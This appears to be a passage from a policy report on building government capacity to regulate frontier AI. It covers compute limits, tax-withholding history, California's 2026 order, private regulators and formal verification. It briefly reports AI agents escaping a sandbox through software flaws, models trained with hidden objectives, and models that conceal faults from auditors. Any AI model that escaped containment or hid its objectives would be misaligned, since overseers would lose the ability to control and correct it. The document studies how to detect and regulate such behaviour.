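| Aim | Close to the danger | A proxy that grows weaker as methods improve |

The most serious problem with a compute limit is that compute becomes a weaker proxy for ability as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every six to eight months, then in two years a limit of 10²⁵ operations will allow models that would take between 8 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶ to train today. To keep the most capable legal models at today's level, Congress would have to cut the limit to about 10²⁴, which roughly 80 H100s could reach in a year. No inspector could expect to find every group of 80 chips. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly if the biggest laboratories stopped training, so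 the limit may take longer to weaken, but it would still only delay superintelligence.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose forbidding training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitoring any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and restricting research into better methods. These measures follow logically from wanting a lasting ban, but they would require inspectors to track equipment that a university department can afford and to judge which scientific papers are too dangerous to write.

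The compute limit is the better choice for a criminal law. A company that runs ten thousand chips past a published limit does so knowingly, but nobody should go to prison because a model turned out more capable than expected. The pause in the Sanders bill already includes a compute limit, and Senator Hawley's 2025 bill sets one at 10²⁶ operations. Congress Docket notes that under Hawley's bill the Energy Secretary could propose a different definition for Congress to approve. Sanders and Casar could adopt that arrangement, keep exceeding the compute limit as the offence, and have the new department use the six traits as evidence that the limit should be lowered.

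## Whether the missing capacity can be built

Nearly every law and proposal discussed so far would work better if the government had more staff, better tests or stronger powers. Supporters can object that governments rarely have these things until a law creates the need for them. If Congress had waited until an agency was ready, it might never have passed an income tax that most workers pay.

### How the United States learned to tax wages

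Congress first tried to collect a permanent income tax at its source in 1913. Anyone who paid a person more than $3,000 a year in salary, interest or other fixed income had to withhold the tax and send it to the Treasury. Mehrotra (2016), in *From Contested Concept to Cornerstone of Administrative Practice*, reports that some lawmakers expected withholding to bring in two-thirds of income tax revenue, but economists later estimated that it brought in less than a quarter. Banks and companies resented doing the government's work, and the tax bureau was too weak to run the system well. Congress dropped withholding after about three years and asked companies only to report what they had paid.

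Withholding came back in the 1930s to fund pensions. Under the Social Security Act of 1935, employers deducted contributions from wages and reported each worker's pay. By mid-1940 the government had processed more than 312 million of these reports and matched over 99 percent of them to workers' accounts without electronic computers, according to Tax Notes (2024).

Meanwhile Congress was extending the income tax to ordinary workers. In 1940 it lowered the exemption for a single person from $1,000 to $800 and made a similar cut for married couples. Experts expected the two changes to add more than two million taxpayers (Tax Notes (2022)). By 1943 the exemption for a single person was $500. The number of returns rose from 26.3 million to 37 million in one year, and the number of taxpayers grew sevenfold between 1939 and 1945.

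The government did collect from them, but Tax Notes calls the 1943 filing season "a near thing". As the March deadline approached, a poll found that only 54 percent of single people who had to file a return knew how much income made filing compulsory. Many others had heard that Congress might cancel a year's tax and were waiting to see if it would. The Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked his staff what would happen if they had to arrest five million people. Returns arrived in a rush in the last days.

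Congress settled the matter that June by requiring employers to withhold 20 percent from most paychecks and forgiving three-quarters of one year's tax, so that people did not have to pay for two years at once. Members of the Senate Finance Committee had argued about how much to forgive, but the committee reported no disagreement among them about how to collect the tax.

These are the receipts in the US government's historical budget tables, in billions of dollars:

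| Fiscal year, ending 30 June | All federal receipts | Individual income tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 14.6 | 3.3 |
| 1943 | 24.0 | 6.5 |
| 1944 | 43.7 | 19.7 |
| 1945 | 45.2 | 18.4 |

Withholding began on 1 July 1943, too late to explain the rise in fiscal 1943. Income tax receipts tripled in its first year, but withholding does not account for all of that increase. Wages were also rising, wartime tax rates were much higher, and some people were still paying what they owed under the old system.

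The American states allow a cleaner comparison because they introduced withholding for state income taxes at different times between 1948 and 1987. *The effects of introducing withholding and third-party reporting on tax collections* (2021) found that revenue rose immediately and permanently by about 29 percent, with tax rates unchanged. When Pennsylvania required withholding for local income taxes in 2012 and merged its many local collectors, collections rose by about 9 percent. *The Effects of Introducing Withholding on Tax Compliance* (Bagchi, 2025) found a larger effect where fewer residents had already been subject to withholding.

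### Why it worked, and whether AI has anything similar

Withholding worked because employers already kept payroll records for their own purposes and had little to gain by understating wages, which they could deduct from their taxable profits. The Treasury also had a reporting system in daily use, though it was built for a simpler job.

Time and staff have helped the IRS far less where nobody else has a record of what people earned. It has taxed the self-employed for more than a century, with thousands of auditors and strong legal powers, yet people still misreport more than half of the income that has little or no outside reporting.

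AI regulators could check a few facts with a third party, as tax authorities check wages with employers. For example, a cloud company could report how much computing it supplied to a developer. But for the facts that matter most, a frontier developer is more like a self-employed worker, who keeps the only records.

A law could make those records harder to alter. Each night the developer would run its logs through a standard formula that turns any file into a 32-byte fingerprint, and send the fingerprint to the regulator. Changing one character of a log would produce a different fingerprint, so an inspector who obtained the logs a year later could tell whether they were the originals. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the developer's research. This system would not stop a developer from leaving something out of the log, but it would help settle disputes about what staff had recorded and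 when.

Governments have sometimes forced an industry to invent what a law required. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 told carmakers to cut certain exhaust gases by 90 percent within about five years, before they had a practical way to do it. Congress and regulators postponed the deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. This is a good precedent for ordering AI companies to do something difficult, but a worse one for ordering them to prove that a model is safe, because officials could already measure exhaust gases and carmakers lacked only a way to reduce them.

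### California's order and the next steps

California is now trying to build capacity and write new rules at the same time. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which gives most of the work to the Government Operations Agency, which runs much of the state's internal administration. The order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

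The order speeds up two laws that Newsom had just signed. Senate Bill 813 sets up a system for certifying "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI models for safety risks. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | The agency sends the governor its recommendations for changing the law |
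| January 2027 | Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office |
| 1 May 2027 | The agency publishes the criteria and application process for verification organisations |
| 1 December 2027 | The agency completes a second set of legal requirements, apparently for the auditor registry |

The order asked the agency to study the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of four ideas: having verification organisations work inside every large frontier developer, having them check the safety documents that developers must file, requiring developers to build a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the state's definition of a reportable incident to cover more cases of lost control. A legislature should want to know whether ideas are feasible before it drafts a law, although eight weeks was a short time to find out.

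The recommendations came out on 18 November and went further than the questions. The Governor of California listed four experts who had advised on them, including Gillian Hadfield, who had earlier proposed a national register of models. Each new power would need something that California does not yet have:

| Recommended power | What the state would need in order to use it |
|---|---|
| Set baseline standards for all AI companies | Staff who can write and update the standards, and a definition of an AI company |
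| Require independent testing during training, development and deployment | Enough certified organisations, with a right of access |
| Order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | An official on call, a standard of evidence, and a way to confirm that the model is off |
| Cap the use of AI to design its own successors | A measure of how much of the design work AI is doing |

The September order raised the possibility of checking developers' reports against standards that a verification organisation found adequate. The November recommendations would have the state set the standards itself. This removes a conflict of interest, since a private body could please its clients by approving easy standards, but it also gives the state the job that needs the most expertise. The standards would cover all AI companies, whereas the order's plan for inspectors inside laboratories applied only to large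 frontier developers. If a statute had the same scope as the recommendations, two-person start-ups would compete with OpenAI for scarce verifiers.

The shutdown power is easier to administer than it may sound, at least for models that run on a company's own computers. Anthropic turned off two models within hours of the Commerce Department's directive in June. An official could confirm from outside that a public service had stopped, but would need access to the company's systems to check for internal copies. No order could switch off copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

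Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the legislature makes verification compulsory, it should leave time between the May criteria and the first required audit. Otherwise developers will need a certificate that nobody is authorized to issue, much as companies in the EU faced a deadline before the technical standards were ready.

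### How large an agency would have to be

The executive order sets dates but assigns no staff or money. Two existing bodies give an idea of the staff and money involved. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year (roughly $88 million). The European Commission planned for about 140 people when it set up its AI Office in 2024, though that number included lawyers, economists and staff who promote the use of AI. The UK institute is one of the strongest government testing teams in the world, but it has no legal power to demand a model, and its yearly budget was less than the $140 million that a training run at California's threshold might cost.

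A mature safety regulator can be much bigger. In 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 2,800 staff and a budget of around $1 billion, mostly from fees on the companies it regulates. California could also charge fees. If five large developers split the cost of a $100 million agency equally, each would pay $20 million a year, or 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. A proposed ballot measure, which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) examined in January, would create an independent California AI Safety Commission with authority over such companies.

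Recruitment is a harder problem than money. The job moves of people who worked on the Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, illustrate this. One of its writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports. Another, Tino Cuéllar, has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the project, has gone to OpenAI.

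The same report warns that a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. It recommends treating SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and it advises California to decide early how detailed companies' safety frameworks must be and how officials will sort urgent incident reports from minor ones. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, similarly argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

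The history of Social Security supports this approach, since its wage reports gave the government years of practice before it needed them for the mass income tax. But officials got that practice by processing reports every day. California's reporting law produced no report on the July attack, so the state will learn little from it unless it first broadens the duty to report.

States can also borrow capacity. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that New York share confidential AI safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. States would not have to build their own systems, but each would still need someone who could understand the reports.

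### Private regulators under a government licence

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way to regulate with a much smaller public agency in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It would work like this:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which write their own detailed rules and check compliance.
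3. Every company in the industry must hire one of them, and may switch to another.
4. The government measures the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator that fails.

A private regulator could pay salaries close to those at AI companies and change its rules in weeks. Competition would push it to find cheaper ways to reach the same result. Government officials would need to check only whether the result was good enough.

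Letting companies choose among private regulators could work well for self-driving cars, because police and insurers record crashes and officials could use those records to compare the regulators. Officials would have no such accident rate for AI catastrophes. A lax regulator and a strict one would both report zero catastrophes until one occurred, and meanwhile the lax one would attract more clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage securities chose and paid the credit rating agencies that graded them, and the agencies gave their highest grade to thousands of securities that later failed.

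Officials could still test the private regulators. Anthropic showed how in 2025, when Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed.

California could plant faults in test models in the same way before certifying a verification organisation. If an organisation found 36 of 40, officials could be fairly confident that it would catch at least three-quarters of similar faults. They would not know how well it would detect faults that nobody had thought to plant, or faults that a model had learned to conceal. The result would still be much better evidence of competence than a list of the organisation's staff and their degrees.

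### Investigators who already have powers

Some agencies can investigate AI companies without a new law. In *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law at both companies. The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. State attorneys general have similar powers, and California's began investigating xAI in January 2026 after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexual images of real people without their consent.

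Agencies with subpoena power can obtain evidence that the Office of Emergency Services can't demand under SB 53. The documents still come from the company, but staff wrote most of them before they knew anyone would investigate. An engineer testifying under oath has a strong personal reason not to lie for an employer. These agencies also already have lawyers who know how to prove a case in court.

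The FTC is limited by the law it enforces, which covers unfair or deceptive business practices. Its strongest cases are against companies that have told the public something false, for instance that they monitor every internal test. A developer that had promised nothing would be much harder to pursue, which gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice of this kind.

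Investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong. The xAI inquiry could begin quickly because anyone could see the images. A dangerous internal experiment would attract attention only if it escaped, as OpenAI's did, or if an employee reported it. The FTC had little more than a thousand staff for the whole American economy, so it could not routinely inspect AI laboratories. The best use of these agencies is probably to enforce specific promises and punish false reports while a specialist body learns the technical work.

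### Claims that a computer can check

In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic described the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. One set of proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size.

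A formal proof can show that code works as specified for every permitted input, which ordinary testing can't do. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them. The proof starts with a precise statement of what the code must do and shows step by step that the code does it. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step, so the official running it doesn't have to trust the company, or the AI that wrote the proof.

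Checking proofs by machine is nearly ideal on the three criteria. Everyone who runs the checker gets the same answer, and a run costs very little. Until recently, though, writing the proofs took too much work for most uses. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

But the proofs cover program code, not how a model will behave. Proving that a model "does not help terrorists" or "does not deceive its developer" would require a precise mathematical statement of that property, and nobody knows how to write one.

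Proofs could still strengthen the safeguards around a model. OpenAI's agents escaped in July largely by exploiting software flaws, and a proof could rule out some kinds of flaw in a sandbox. It could also show that a kill switch always ends the program it controls, or that the software recording a chip's activity can't skip an entry. An official would have to confirm that the company was running the verified code and had connected it properly. Calling a product "formally verified" might also mislead customers into thinking that the model itself had been verified.

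### Telling a slow start from a dead end

People who want legislators to act now have a good argument about incentives. No agency hires inspectors for a duty that doesn't exist, and few private firms will train verifiers until someone must pay for verification. The experts who could do the work will take other jobs. So if a government waits for capacity before it legislates, that capacity may never develop.

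Passing an unworkable law can also make matters worse. When Prohibition began in 1920, the federal government had about 1,500 agents to enforce it nationwide. Smugglers prospered, and many officials took bribes, as Smith would have predicted. Congress still hadn't built an adequate system when Prohibition was repealed 13 years later. An AI law would probably produce more paperwork than bribery. If the state certified models that nobody could properly assess, customers might trust them more than they had before the law, and companies that took real precautions would get the same certificate as those that didn't.

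To help find out whether the missing capacity can be built, a regulator could give two qualified teams the same model and records and ask each to judge separately whether the developer had met the standard. If each team decided by tossing a coin, they would agree on about half of the cases, so 60 percent agreement would be a poor result for experts. If agreement rose to 90 percent over three years, the regulator would be learning to apply the rule. If it stayed at 60 percent, hiring more people would produce more disagreement.

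The two teams could agree because they share the same mistake, so the regulator should also track how many planted faults they find, and whether they find more with extra time or access. If better access helps, that would suggest the regulator needs more legal power, which a legislature can grant. If skilled teams with full access still miss most of the faults, the science isn't good enough yet, and the money would do more good in research than in enforcement.

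The reasons for missed deadlines also matter. An agency that can't fill its posts may need higher salaries, but if it has filled them and still can't define what counts as passing, it probably has a rule that no one can apply yet.

Legislators could write these trials into the law. A duty to certify a model's safety might take effect in 2029 only if the trial results had reached a published level, and lapse if they had not reached it by 2032. The duty to keep detailed logs should start at once, because it needs few experts and because even better examiners hired in 2029 couldn't examine records that a company deleted in 2027.
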